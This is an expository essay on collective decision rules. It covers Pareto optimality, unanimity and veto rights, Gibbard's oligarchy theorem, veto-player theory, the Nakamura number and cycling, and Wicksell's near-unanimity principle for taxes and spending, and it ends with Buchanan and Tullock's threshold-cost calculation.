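In *The most misleading definition in economics*, John Quiggin (2015) objected to the word "optimal" because it suggests a single best outcome, when there are usually many Pareto optima. If Ann, Ben and Carla can pay one another freely and can have at most 21 between them, every division of the 21 is Pareto-optimal, including one that gives Ann all of it.

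Majority rule can also produce a Pareto-optimal outcome. In *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock model three people who share a grant from outside, where any two of them can take the whole sum. If two people take half each and leave the third with nothing, the result is Pareto-optimal, because the group's total gain is as large as it could be. A unanimity rule also ensures that nobody ends up with less than they started with, so the outcome depends heavily on where they started.

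This table shows what each person could end up with under a unanimity rule, from three starting points. In each case the group starts with 12 and can gain 9 more.

| Status quo | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 1) | 10 to 19 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| (1, 10, 1) | 1 to 10 | 10 to 19 | 1 to 10 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4 to 13 | 4 to 13 | 4 to 13 |

Only one full division of the 21, (10, 10, 1), is possible from both the first and second starting points. An equal split of 7 each is possible only from the third.

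Markets have the same property. HET Website's *The Paretian System* describes a theory in which a planner who wants a more equal result can redistribute what people own at the outset and then leave the rest to competition, which will still reach a Pareto optimum. Under a unanimity rule, the redistribution would fail because the people who own the most would object.

In *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games*, Hargreaves Heap and Ismail (2021) proved a general result about games whose players pursue their own interests but may not harm one another. Every starting point leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, and any such outcome can arise from some starting point. A rule against harm therefore excludes no efficient outcome, however unequal, until someone specifies the starting point from which to measure harm.

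### Sen's objection

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970, expanded in 2017), Amartya Sen made the best-known objection to relying on Pareto optimality. A society can be Pareto-optimal while some people live in luxury and others starve, as long as nobody can help the starving without taking something from the rich. In Sen's example, if stopping the burning of Rome would have made the emperor Nero worse off, then letting him burn it was Pareto-optimal.

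If the Romans had no way to buy Nero off, Rome burnt and Rome saved are both Pareto-optimal, so the Pareto criterion doesn't rank one above the other. Under a unanimity rule, the outcome depends on the default. Any Roman can save the city if it stands unless everyone agrees to burn it, but Nero can veto the rescue if he may burn the city unless everyone agrees to stop him.

A defender of the criterion can reply that Pareto optimality was only meant as a minimum, and that a good state should be other things as well. This is a reasonable defence of the criterion, but it doesn't support the unanimity rule. Requiring a good state to be Pareto-optimal doesn't mean requiring every change to be a Pareto improvement. The reform that Ann blocked produces a Pareto-optimal state and still makes her worse off. To justify her veto, we need a further reason to protect what she already has, such as the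 one Buchanan and Tullock looked for in the costs of collective decisions.

Sen also questioned the criterion in cases where everyone agrees. In his example, a prude and his less inhibited neighbour have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, and his second choice is to read it himself. If each decides what he reads, the neighbour reads the book and the prude doesn't. But both would prefer that the prude read it instead, so a unanimity rule would pass that proposal. Sen concluded that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with letting people decide their own private affairs.

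### Gibbard's oligarchy theorem

A group can choose to put a veto in its rules, but Allan Gibbard proved that vetoes also follow from conditions that don't explicitly include them.

His starting point was Arrow's theorem, which concerns choices among three or more options. Majority rule can go round in circles in such cases. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Arrow looked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out:

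- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a group ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two. This condition is *independence*.
- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group always shares.

He proved that no rule meets all five. One response is to relax the second condition so that the group's strict preferences must still be *transitive* (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), but its indifference need not be. For example, a person may be unable to taste each single grain of sugar added to a cup of coffee, yet clearly taste the difference after a thousand grains.

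In 1969, Sen found a rule that meets the weakened conditions, though he noted that most people would not find it attractive. Gibbard showed in the same year that every other such rule has a similar defect. With at least three options and a finite number of people, there is always some group, the *oligarchy* (a dictator if it has only one member), with two powers. If all its members strictly prefer X to Y, society does too. If even one member strictly prefers Y to X, society does not prefer X to Y. Gibbard called this "a vastly unsatisfactory system, a liberum veto oligarchy" in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), where the result finally appeared in print. The liberum veto was the right of a single deputy to stop the old Polish parliament.

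The proof looks for the smallest group that can get its way:

1. Call a group *decisive* if society prefers X to Y whenever all the group's members do, for any two options and whatever anyone else thinks. Everyone together is decisive, by Arrow's third condition.
2. If two groups are decisive, so are the people who belong to both. Suppose these people prefer X to Z. By independence, we can add an option Y anywhere in people's rankings without affecting how society ranks X and Z. Place it so that everyone in one group prefers X to Y and everyone in the other prefers Y to Z. Society then prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and so prefers X to Z, even if everyone outside the overlap disagrees. The overlap can't be empty, because society would then prefer X to Z even if everybody preferred Z.
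3. Since the number of people is finite, taking overlaps again and again leads to a smallest decisive group, which lies inside every other decisive group.
4. Each of its members has a veto. Suppose Ann is a member and prefers X to Y, but society prefers Y to X. Add an option Z that Ann ranks between the two and everyone else ranks above both. Everyone prefers Z to Y, so society does, and since it prefers Y to X, it must prefer Z to X. The others have now prevailed over Ann's opposition on one pair of options. A similar argument extends this to every pair, so the others are decisive without her. But every decisive group contains the smallest one, which includes Ann. This is a contradiction, so society can't have preferred Y to X.

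*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) proves a related result in the same way, for rules that may leave some options unranked and that satisfy only a weaker form of independence. *Arrovian juntas* explains why stricter conditions reduce the oligarchy to one person. If two members with vetoes disagree about X and Y, society can't rank either above the other, so a rule that must always produce a strict ranking can have only one such member.

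### The Pareto-extension rule

Gibbard's theorem doesn't specify how large the oligarchy is. If we add May's condition of anonymity, which requires a rule to treat voters alike, the oligarchy must include everyone. Under Sen's *Pareto-extension rule*, the standard example, society prefers X to Y if X is a Pareto improvement on Y, and is indifferent between them if neither is a Pareto improvement on the other.

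For Ann, Ben and Carla, this rule ranks (11, 5, 5) above (10, 1, 1) but ranks (9, 6, 6) equal to each of them. Arrow's conditions rule out such intransitive indifference, but Gibbard's allow it.

The Pareto-extension rule also goes further than the Pareto criterion. The criterion doesn't rank (10, 1, 1) against (9, 6, 6), but the rule treats them as equally good, as it would Rome burnt and Rome saved. Robbins's doubts don't support this step, because if we can't compare Nero's loss with the Romans' gain, we can't conclude that the two are equal.

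The Pareto-extension rule ranks options without favouring the status quo, but a group that keeps the status quo whenever the rule gives a tie is using a unanimity rule.

A threshold short of unanimity avoids the vetoes but breaks one of Gibbard's other conditions. Take 100 voters, a threshold of 67 and three options:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 34 | X, Y, Z |
| 33 | Z, X, Y |
| 33 | Y, Z, X |

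Suppose Z is the status quo. A vote of 67 replaces it with Y, and another vote of 67 replaces Y with X. Now 66 voters prefer Z to X, but they are one vote short of restoring it. The group has strictly preferred Y to Z and X to Y without preferring X to Z, and the order of the proposals has determined the outcome.

Arrow had defended transitivity by arguing that it prevents this kind of path dependence. The economist Charles Plott later showed that transitive strict preference is enough to prevent it. If people divide the options into batches, choose the best from each and then choose among those, the division does not affect the result. Under the Pareto-extension rule, however, that result is the whole set of Pareto-optimal options. A group that votes on one Pareto improvement at a time will stop at the first Pareto-optimal state it reaches, so the order of proposals matters under a unanimity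 rule as well.

Relaxing independence a little doesn't remove the veto either. A weaker version lets people's views of other options turn a group preference for X over Y into a tie, but not reverse it. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) reports Baigent's 1987 theorem that somebody still has a veto under any rule that meets this version, respects unanimous preferences and always produces a full ranking.

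All these results assume that a rule can use only people's rankings. Sen extended Arrow's framework to include how much people gain or lose and how those amounts compare between people. With that information, a rule could weigh Ann's loss of 1 against the others' combined gain of 10 and adopt the reform without giving anyone a veto. Robbins thought such comparisons had no scientific basis, although few people would hesitate to compare Nero's gain from burning Rome with the other Romans' losses.

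## How each added veto narrows the changes available

A proposal that several people can veto has to suit all of them. The room this leaves for change depends partly on how many veto holders there are and partly on what they want. The political scientist George Tsebelis used this idea in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) to compare how easily different countries can change their policies. He used the term *veto player* for anyone who must agree to a change, which can be a person, a party or a chamber of parliament.

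### Four veto holders on a line

Suppose a public insurer pays 60% of medical bills and could pay any share from 0 to 100%. Each veto holder has a favourite share and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Someone who favours 50% is 10 points away from the status quo, so they accept any change that lands between 40% and 60%. In general, a holder's acceptable range runs from the status quo to the point equally far on the other side of their favourite. A change can pass only if it lies in every holder's range.

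| Veto holder added | Range this holder accepts | Range still open to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Favours 30 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 |
| Favours 50 | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 |
| Favours 58 | 56 to 60 | 56 to 60 |
| Favours 65 | 60 to 70 | nothing except 60 itself |

The third veto holder also wants a lower number but rejects any cut of more than 4 points, so the largest possible change falls from 20 points to 4. The fourth wants a higher number, so no change can pass. Adding a veto never widens the range of possible changes, because a change that satisfies four people also satisfies any three of them.

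The range also limits whoever makes the proposals. When only the first two holders have vetoes, the one who favours 30 could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 40 and get it. Once the third has a veto, the best that proposer can get is 56.

When preferences lie on a line, a veto makes no difference if its holder is between the two outermost holders. For example, a holder who favours 40 would accept every change that holders at 30 and 50 both accept, wherever the status quo is. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) describes the extra player as *absorbed* by the others.

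The same is true when policy has two dimensions, such as defence spending and social spending. A new veto holder whose favourite policy lies inside the area enclosed by the existing holders' favourites never blocks a change they would all accept. To see why, suppose every existing holder prefers a proposal to the status quo, but the new holder doesn't. The existing holders' favourites then all lie on the proposal's side of the line that cuts the segment between the two policies in half at right angles, and the new holder's does not. The new holder's favourite must therefore lie outside the area.

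French presidents can refuse to sign government decrees. This rarely matters when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. But when President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees. The majority then had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

With holders at 30, 50, 58 and 65, any status quo between 30 and 65 will survive. If the policy is at 60, an election that replaces the holder at 30 with one at 45 changes nothing. Agreeing on a change is much easier when the status quo is outside that range. Tsebelis used the term "status quo" but noted that "default solution" was more appropriate. If the insurer's funding ran out unless the four holders renewed it, the default would be 0, and they could agree on any number up to 60.

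People can also gain vetoes that no constitution gives them. Suppose the share is now 60, five equal parties favour shares of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and any three can pass a law in parliament. The parties at 10, 30 and 50 could lower the share to 45. But if the parties at 50, 70 and 90 have formed a government and act only when all three agree, each has a veto. The share then stays at 60, because the party at 50 wants it lower and the other two want it higher.

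### Do governments with more distant veto players change less?

*Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), Tsebelis's first test of the theory, covered laws on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments produced fewer significant laws when their parties were further apart, but the sample contained only 75 such laws.

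In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (2017), Angelova, Bäck and colleagues coded more than 1,000 country reports and counted about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in thirteen countries over twenty years. They used election manifestos to place parties on a left–right scale, then measured the distance between the leftmost and rightmost parties in each government.

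Across all governments, this distance had no detectable effect on the number of reforms, but it did have an effect in *minimal winning* coalitions, where the government loses its majority if any one party leaves. The predicted number of reforms in these coalitions fell from about 21 a year to about 14 as the distance rose from its lowest value to its highest. This fits the theory, because each party most clearly has a veto in these governments. A larger coalition can outvote a surplus member, and a minority government needs votes from parties outside it. Tsebelis's smaller sample had shown the same pattern, which makes it less likely to be a fluke. However, a count of reforms measures only how often governments act, and the theory is also about how far they can move policy.

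The political scientist David Mayhew found that the United States passed about as many significant laws when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis attributed this to the Senate, where a large enough minority can block most bills whoever is president. A party with such a minority therefore gains little extra power to block by also holding the presidency.

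Veto holders don't always use their power. *Reforming the equilibrium* (König and Finke, 2007) examines the negotiations over the European Union's constitutional treaty, where 25 governments each had a veto and disagreed about 65 issues. If they had settled each issue separately, any one government that preferred the existing treaty could have blocked change on that issue. They nevertheless agreed on a text that changed about as many provisions as it kept. Governments could accept a loss on one issue in return for a gain on another. Those that preferred the status quo also tended to hold back their vetoes when their own parliaments or voters favoured reform. French and Dutch voters then rejected the treaty in 2005 referendums.

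### What stability is good for

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) set out to compare institutions without saying which were better. Whether people want policy to be hard to change depends largely on whether they like the current policy. But stability can be valuable in itself. A company deciding whether to build a power station will want to know that the next government can't easily cut the price the company may charge. The current government's promise to keep that price is more credible if several veto holders would have to agree to a cut.

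The same vetoes make a promise hard to reverse when it turns out to be a bad one. Tsebelis argued that policy deadlock can bring down governments in parliamentary systems and whole regimes in presidential ones. It can also leave judges and officials to make the decisions that politicians can't.

### Cycles and the Nakamura number

Vetoes and high thresholds can also prevent cycles, such as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the earlier example with 100 voters and a threshold of 67, the group was one vote short of a cycle. No other combination of individual rankings of three options could produce a cycle at that threshold either.

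If each change needs q of n votes, a cycle of changes must have at least n/(n − q) steps, rounded up. Nobody can be in the winning group at every step, because that person's own preferences would go round in a circle. Every voter must therefore be left out of at least one winning group. Each group leaves out at most n − q voters, so a cycle of k steps is possible only if k(n − q) is at least n.

This figure is the *Nakamura number*, which Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, define for any voting rule as the smallest number of winning groups with no member in common. For 100 voters and a threshold of 67, 100/33 is slightly more than 3, so the Nakamura number is 4. Four options can indeed cycle:

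| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 25 | A, B, C, D |
| 25 | B, C, D, A |
| 25 | C, D, A, B |
| 25 | D, A, B, C |

Here 75 voters prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C, 75 prefer C to D, and 75 prefer D to A. Kenjiro Nakamura proved the general result in 1979. As *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2011) states it, a rule always leaves at least one option unbeaten if and only if the number of options is finite and below the Nakamura number.

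| Threshold out of 100 | Fewest options that can cycle |
|---|---|
| 51 | 3 |
| 66 | 3 |
| 67 | 4 |
| 76 | 5 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 99 | 100 |
| 100 | no number is enough |

A single veto holder rules out cycles, even if everyone else decides by bare majority. The veto holder belongs to every winning group, so the Nakamura number is infinite. The committee of nine whose chair has a veto can't cycle, but it can get stuck with an option that the other eight members all dislike.

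### The 64% result

A budget can take thousands of values, so votes on it can cycle even with a threshold of 67. In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988), Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed that a threshold of 64% prevents cycles for any number of options if voters' preferences are similar enough. In the simplest version, each policy is a point in a space with one dimension per issue, and voters prefer whichever policy is closer to their favourite. The density of these favourites must be concave, which roughly means that voters can be spread evenly or concentrated towards the middle but can't form separate clusters.

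The proof depends on the mean voter's position, which is the average of all voters' favourite positions. Under these assumptions, any straight cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the voters, or about 36.8%, on each side, however many issues there are. For example, if voters are spread evenly over a triangle, a cut through the mean parallel to one edge divides them 4/9 to 5/9.

When a group chooses between two policies, the line halfway between them separates their supporters. If one side has 64% of the voters, the mean voter must be on it. Otherwise, a parallel cut through the mean voter's position would leave at most 36% on one side, which is too few. So every change that wins 64% of the vote brings policy closer to the mean voter, who in effect has a veto but may not be a real person. Policy can't cycle, because it can't keep getting closer to a fixed point and still return to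 where it started.

The assumption about clusters matters because cycles are possible even at a threshold of 66% if voters form three equal camps at the corners of a triangle. Two camps can then outvote the third at every step. A deeply divided society may therefore need a higher threshold to prevent cycles, and will also find that threshold harder to reach.

### When a majority rejects what it would end up liking

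Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that the status quo can have an advantage even under simple majority rule, without any vetoes, when people don't know how a reform will affect them personally.

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform that gives 1 to each winner and takes 1 from each loser. Forty know they will win. Among the other sixty, twenty will gain and forty will lose, but nobody knows who. Each of the sixty has a one-in-three chance of gaining, so each expects to lose a third on average and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40. Had it passed, sixty people would have been better off and would have voted to keep it. The reform fails even if everyone knows this in advance, because the sixty uncertain voters vote according to their own chances.

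The opposite mistake, adopting a reform that most people lose from, is easier to correct. Suppose forty people know they will lose, while among the other sixty, forty will gain and twenty will lose. Not knowing which group they are in, all sixty expect to gain, and the reform passes by 60 to 40. Once its effects are clear, the twenty can join the original forty to repeal it. Uncertainty can therefore keep a popular reform out permanently but will keep an unpopular one in place only until people learn how it affects them. This difference arises even though simple majority rule is neutral in May's sense, because people find out who gains from a reform only if it is tried.

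This can happen even if no one is timid or attached to the existing arrangement, but it depends on the numbers. If winners gained more than twice what losers lost, the sixty uncertain voters would support the first reform. The forty known winners could also pay each of the others slightly more than a third in advance, which would take just over half their own gains. If they could pay only after the reform made them richer, they would have to promise the money, and the sixty people who turned out to be winners could vote to break that promise.

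Fernandez and Rodrik cited Taiwan, South Korea, Turkey and Chile, where authoritarian governments imposed trade reforms that businesses first opposed and later defended. These cases fit the model, though the businesses may also have changed their minds because they adapted to the new policy.

### Rules that govern their own amendment

A group can also vote on its voting threshold, and the current threshold then has the advantage of being the status quo. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson called a voting rule *self-stable* if no other rule would win enough votes under it to replace it. In their model, people who expect to support most future proposals want a low threshold, while those who expect to oppose them want a high one.

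Suppose 60 of a group's 100 members prefer a threshold of 51 votes and the other 40 prefer 67. If the threshold is 51, only 40 members will vote to raise it. If it is 67, 60 members will vote to lower it, which is seven too few. Both thresholds are self-stable when these are the only alternatives, so the group keeps whichever one it started with. Yudkowsky worried about this kind of inertia in the programmers' first procedure.

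Many constitutions set one threshold for ordinary laws and a higher one for amendments. Barberà and Jackson proved that some groups have no self-stable rule if laws and amendments must share a threshold, but that every group has a self-stable combination if the two can differ. In one example, a threshold of 51 for laws and 67 for amendments is self-stable, but swapping them is not, because 60 members could then use the amendment threshold of 51 to lower the threshold for laws.

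People who want to change a constitution, or to prevent others from changing it, therefore have reason to start with the amendment rule. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* describes cases in which people revised the amendment rule with the immediate aim of making ordinary amendments feasible or impossible.

A self-stable rule isn't necessarily a good one. If a unanimity rule also covers its own amendment, a single member who benefits from it can keep it in force even when everyone else wants to change it. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a Charter amendment that would remove its veto, and Poland-Lithuania eventually protected the liberum veto by law.

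## Wicksell's near-unanimity rule for taxes and spending

Knut Wicksell wanted parliaments to get nearly everyone's consent before they spent public money. In *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1896), he argued that this could work if each vote settled both what the state would buy and who would pay for it.

Wicksell's model was ordinary buying and selling, where nobody has to pay more for something than they think it is worth. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023) cites an unpublished manuscript in which Wicksell asked only that taxation be as just as this kind of exchange. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017) quotes the essay as calling it "a blatant injustice" to make people pay for activities that do nothing for them or even work against them.

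### What he objected to in majority taxation

Parliaments of Wicksell's day voted on spending and revenue separately, and a bare majority could decide both. Whoever held the majority could therefore approve the spending they wanted and make others pay for it. According to Thomas, Wicksell also feared that spending would grow out of control, and that the wealthy would keep too much influence over taxes even if everyone could vote.

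Wicksell was on the political left, and he thought the lower classes urgently needed protection, at least in Sweden. He said they were "not beasts of burden" and should not have to pay for things they saw no use in, perhaps with very good reason. But he also expected democracy to advance, and he did not want the propertied classes to bear the whole tax burden. He took some pride in seeking justice both for the class he came from and for the one that increasingly had his sympathy.

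### A project that costs 90

Suppose a project costs 90 and is worth 50 to Ann, 40 to Ben and 10 to Carla. This table compares two ways of dividing the cost:

| | Worth | Equal share | Gain or loss | Adjusted share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 30 | +20 | 45 | +5 |
| Ben | 40 | 30 | +10 | 36 | +4 |
| Carla | 10 | 30 | −20 | 9 | +1 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | +10 | 90 | +10 |

With equal shares, the project passes two votes to one under majority rule, and Carla loses 20. Under a unanimity rule, she blocks it. With the adjusted shares, each person pays 90% of what the project is worth to them, so all three gain and can vote for it.

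Wicksell claimed that for any project worth more than it costs, there is always, in theory, a way to divide the cost that everyone would accept. He regarded parliament's failure to find such a division as the only possible proof that a project isn't worth its cost.

Under majority rule with equal shares, the result of a vote does not show whether the project is worth its cost. If the project were worth 40, 35 and 5 to the three voters, it would pass two to one, although it would cost 10 more than it was worth. If it were worth 70, 20 and 20, it would fail two to one, despite being worth 20 more than it cost.

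A single rejection does not prove much under unanimity either. Carla's vote against equal shares shows only that 30 is too much for her, so parliament has to consider several ways of dividing the project's cost before it gives up.

In this example, Ann could pay anything from 40 to 50, Ben from 30 to 40 and Carla from nothing to 10, as long as the total is 90. The rule doesn't determine who gets the surplus of 10, so each has a reason to hold out for a better share.

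### Why each proposal needs its own tax

If the three approve the project first and discuss taxes afterwards, Carla's position is much worse. The 90 is already committed, so she can no longer choose to go without the project and keep her money. Ann or Ben would have to pay for any reduction in her share. Wicksell observed that it then seems as though only a simple majority could settle the taxes.

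Voting on spending and taxes together restores the option of doing neither. Wicksell expected this change to lead eventually to a minority veto. Once members were choosing among complete packages, they would have to admit that a package that satisfied everybody was fairer than one that suited a chance majority at other people's expense.

Wicksell thought parliaments could begin without amending their constitutions. In most countries, parties already had the right to approve a budget item on condition that a particular source of revenue paid for it. An item did not need its own kind of tax or a separate fund, since revenue and spending could be linked purely in the accounts.

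### Lindahl's tax shares

In 1919, Wicksell's student Erik Lindahl extended the idea to projects whose size can vary. Suppose a park costs 90 per hectare. The first hectare is worth 50 to Ann, 40 to Ben and 10 to Carla. The second is worth 45, 36 and 9 to them, and the third 40, 32 and 8. If they pay 50%, 40% and 10% of the cost, each hectare costs them 45, 36 and 9. All three gain from the first hectare, break even on the second and would lose on the third, so they agree on the size of the park as well as the tax. These percentages are called *Lindahl shares*. Each person pays a price per unit equal to what the last unit is worth to them, and together the prices cover that unit's cost.

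### Why he settled for less than unanimity

Full unanimity would let a single member stop a project that everyone else wanted, or demand large concessions for agreeing to it. Wagner, in *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy*, says that Wicksell therefore kept unanimity as a principle but accepted approximate unanimity in practice, with three-quarters and seven-eighths as illustrations. Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, also lists five-eighths. In a parliament of 100, 26 members could block a proposal under a three-quarters threshold, and 13 could under seven-eighths. Blocking would take 38 members under five-eighths, so that threshold is hard to describe as near-unanimity.

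Wagner compares choosing a threshold to balancing two kinds of error. A higher threshold stops more projects that aren't worth their cost to the people paying for them, but it also causes more worthwhile projects to fail in bargaining.

A lower threshold also leaves small minorities exposed. Suppose 90 members of parliament represent people who, like Ann and Ben, would gain from the project with equal shares, while ten represent people in Carla's position. Equal shares would pass even under the seven-eighths rule. The scheme protects a minority only if it has enough seats to block, which depends on how parliament is elected. Wicksell assumed proportional representation, which he thought would make parliament reasonably representative of the population.

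Wicksell also expected critics to say that minorities would abuse a veto. He replied that all power can be abused, and that minorities obstruct out of despair when others have trampled on their rights. They would have less need to obstruct if they could defend their interests openly. He added that others could retaliate against a minority that abused its veto, whereas nothing could restrain a majority if the minority could not legally escape its demands. This argument is persuasive for groups that mainly want to be left alone, but less so for groups that can profit by refusing to agree.

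### Honest statements of benefit

Only Ann knows that the project is worth 50 to her. If she says 41 and the others tell the truth, the stated benefits total 91, and the project still seems worth its cost of 90. If the three then pay in proportion to their stated benefits, her share falls from 45 to about 40.5. But if Ben also understates his benefit by 9, the total falls to 82, and they reject a project that would have made them all better off.

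If people paid for street lighting by voluntary donation, someone could refuse and still enjoy the light. Wicksell's rule removes that temptation. Consent is voluntary, but once a package passes, the state collects the tax from everyone, so a group that blocks the package rather than pay its share has to go without the lighting. People therefore lose more by refusing, but the rule doesn't make them honest about how much they would be willing to pay. Lindahl's shares depend on the same honesty, as Filoso points out, since nobody can set the right prices without knowing what each unit is worth to each person.

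### A just starting distribution

Even if Carla is honest, she might value the project at only 10 because she is poor, not because she needs it less than Ann does. A rule that weighs what people would pay and lets them veto any loss takes the existing distribution of money as given.

Wicksell wrote that just taxation tacitly presupposes a just distribution of wealth and income, and that the case for a minority veto assumes the state has recognised everyone's property and was right to do so. Someone who has to give back what he had no right to isn't making a sacrifice, so he has no claim to compensation.

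Wicksell held that the community had a duty, not merely a right, to revise any existing property rights and sources of income that were doubtful, or indefensible by the current sense of justice. He thought it would be asking too much to make the revision depend entirely on the consent of the people with most to lose.

But Wicksell didn't want a bare majority to decide on property reforms either. He thought a reform should have the support of as many people as possible, or at least of an overwhelming majority. His reason was mainly social stability, not that the owners were entitled to such a majority.

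Wicksell considered the objection that if a majority may decide who owns what, it may also decide how much tax each person pays. He answered that openly abolishing a kind of property right is quite different from taking people's property whenever the state needs money. Abolition can leave recognised property alone and change mostly what people gain in future, he argued, while taking property as needed leaves none of it safe.

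His favourite example was urban land. The assessed value of taxable property in Stockholm rose from 177 million kronor in 1875 to 469 million in 1890. He attributed a quarter of this to the land itself and calculated that landowners had gained 73 million, worth about 3 million a year at 4% interest, mostly because the city had grown. He proposed that from a fixed date the public should take most of any further rise that owners hadn't brought about themselves, with a generous allowance for their effort and risk. He thought it best to start while prices were steady, because in a boom many owners would already have paid for the rise they expected.

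Wicksell was more doubtful about inheritance taxes. Thomas says that Wicksell proposed confiscatory ones, but in the essay Wicksell called it an illusion that they could remove the evils of the existing distribution while the rest of the economic order stayed in place. He preferred John Stuart Mill's idea of limiting how much any one person may receive, which would leave owners free to choose who received their property. An ordinary inheritance tax would need the same near-unanimous consent as other taxes.

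Filoso argues that Wicksell's two demands conflict, because making the distribution just would impose losses on the rich that a unanimity rule could never authorise. This is too strong, since Wicksell expressly denied the owners a veto over such reforms, but his special majority could give them one in practice. If a reform of land ownership needs seven-eighths of parliament, landowners with 13% of the seats can block it. This was a serious possibility in a country where, by Wicksell's own account, the wealthy had more than their share of power over legislation.

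### Taxes and spending already in force

Wicksell made another exception for spending that the state already owed, such as interest on the public debt. Parliament has to find this money somehow, so a veto can block one way of raising it but can't give anyone the option of not paying. He suggested using any revenue from property reforms for such payments first.

Old taxes are harder to fit into the scheme. Suppose a law exempts Ann's land from tax and stays in force until parliament repeals it. If repeal takes seven-eighths of the votes, a small group of landowners can keep the exemption and make everyone else pay for the services the landowners use. The veto would then preserve the kind of injustice it was meant to prevent. Wicksell thought the community should revise doubtful gains without the beneficiaries' consent, and this exemption seems to be such a gain, though by his standard revising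 it would still take more than a bare majority.

If every tax instead expired unless parliament renewed it together with the spending it paid for, a veto would protect the taxpayers rather than Ann's exemption. Wicksell complained that many European constitutions did almost the opposite, making taxes as easy as possible to approve and budgets as hard as possible to refuse. But he was willing to start by tying taxes only to new spending, which would leave old taxes and privileges in place.

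### What Buchanan and others took from Wicksell

James Buchanan found Wicksell's untranslated book in a Chicago library soon after finishing his doctorate, and later translated part of it for a 1958 anthology. In his 1986 Nobel lecture, he called Wicksell the most important precursor of public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics. Buchanan took from Wicksell the idea of politics as a kind of exchange, in which people agree to pay for things they want.

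Filoso argues that Buchanan changed the purpose of unanimity from justice to efficiency and dropped the requirement that the starting distribution be just. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock also moved the demand for unanimity from individual budgets to the choice of constitutional rules. Buchanan made agreement the only test of the status quo, but Wicksell thought people could also condemn a property right under the current sense of justice, even if its owner objected.

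*The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) traces the work of the economist Richard Musgrave to the same essay, though he drew very different conclusions from it. Musgrave kept the condition of a just distribution and gave up unanimity where the two conflicted. One branch of government would use compulsory taxes, based on ability to pay, to correct the distribution of income. Another would then provide public goods according to benefit and consent. This scheme is closer to Wicksell in its aims, but it relies on repeatedly taxing people to correct the results of the market, whereas Wicksell had wanted to reform the property rules themselves.

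The essay has no settled place on the political spectrum. *Wicksell and the Scandinavian and public choice traditions* contrasts Wicksell's standing in public choice with a Scandinavian view of him as the forefather of Sweden's modern socialist economy. Huhnholz notes that Buchanan's contract theory drew on Wicksell's progressive work but has a reputation as an ideology of austerity. Wicksell expected the state to take on more activities under the near-unanimity rule, because people would stop opposing useful institutions once they knew they would never have to pay more than their representatives had accepted.

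Some modern supermajority rules resemble Wicksell's proposal but omit the pairing of spending with taxes that made it work. According to Filoso, sixteen American states require a supermajority to raise taxes, including two-thirds in California and three-quarters in Arkansas, and the requirement applies only to revenue. Where a simple majority can approve spending, a legislature can commit to a programme and then fail to pass the tax to pay for it.

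## Buchanan and Tullock's calculation of the best threshold

Wicksell suggested three-quarters and seven-eighths as possible thresholds but had no way of choosing between them. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a method in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which threshold a self-interested person would want before knowing what proposals would come up or who would gain from them.

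### External costs and decision costs

*External costs* are what a person expects to lose through other people's decisions. They are highest when any single member can commit the whole group. The book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, describes a hypothetical town that pays for street repairs out of a property tax and carries out any repair a resident requests. Suppose 100 households share the costs equally, and each household's repair costs 1,000 but is worth 300 to it. A household pays 10 towards its own repair, so it asks for one. Once all 100 have asked, each has paid 1,000 for a repair worth 300 to it.

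External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under a unanimity rule, because nobody will consent to a loss. But *decision costs*, the time and effort of reaching agreement, rise. Supporters of a proposal that needs 60 votes out of 100 can replace a member who asks for too much, but they can't if it needs all 100. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in a large group, decision costs under unanimity might approach infinity once they included the value of all the agreements that people never reach.

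The best threshold is the one with the lowest total cost. Buchanan and Tullock drew the cost curves without numbers, so the following formulas are only an illustration. Let *s* be the share of the group that must agree, and suppose external costs are 100(1 − *s*)² and decision costs are 40*s*².

| Share who must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total | Total if decision costs are 100*s*² |
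|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| 60% | 16 | 14.4 | 30.4 | 52 |
| 71% | 8.4 | 20.2 | 28.6 | 58.8 |
| 80% | 4 | 25.6 | 29.6 | 68 |
| 90% | 1 | 32.4 | 33.4 | 82 |
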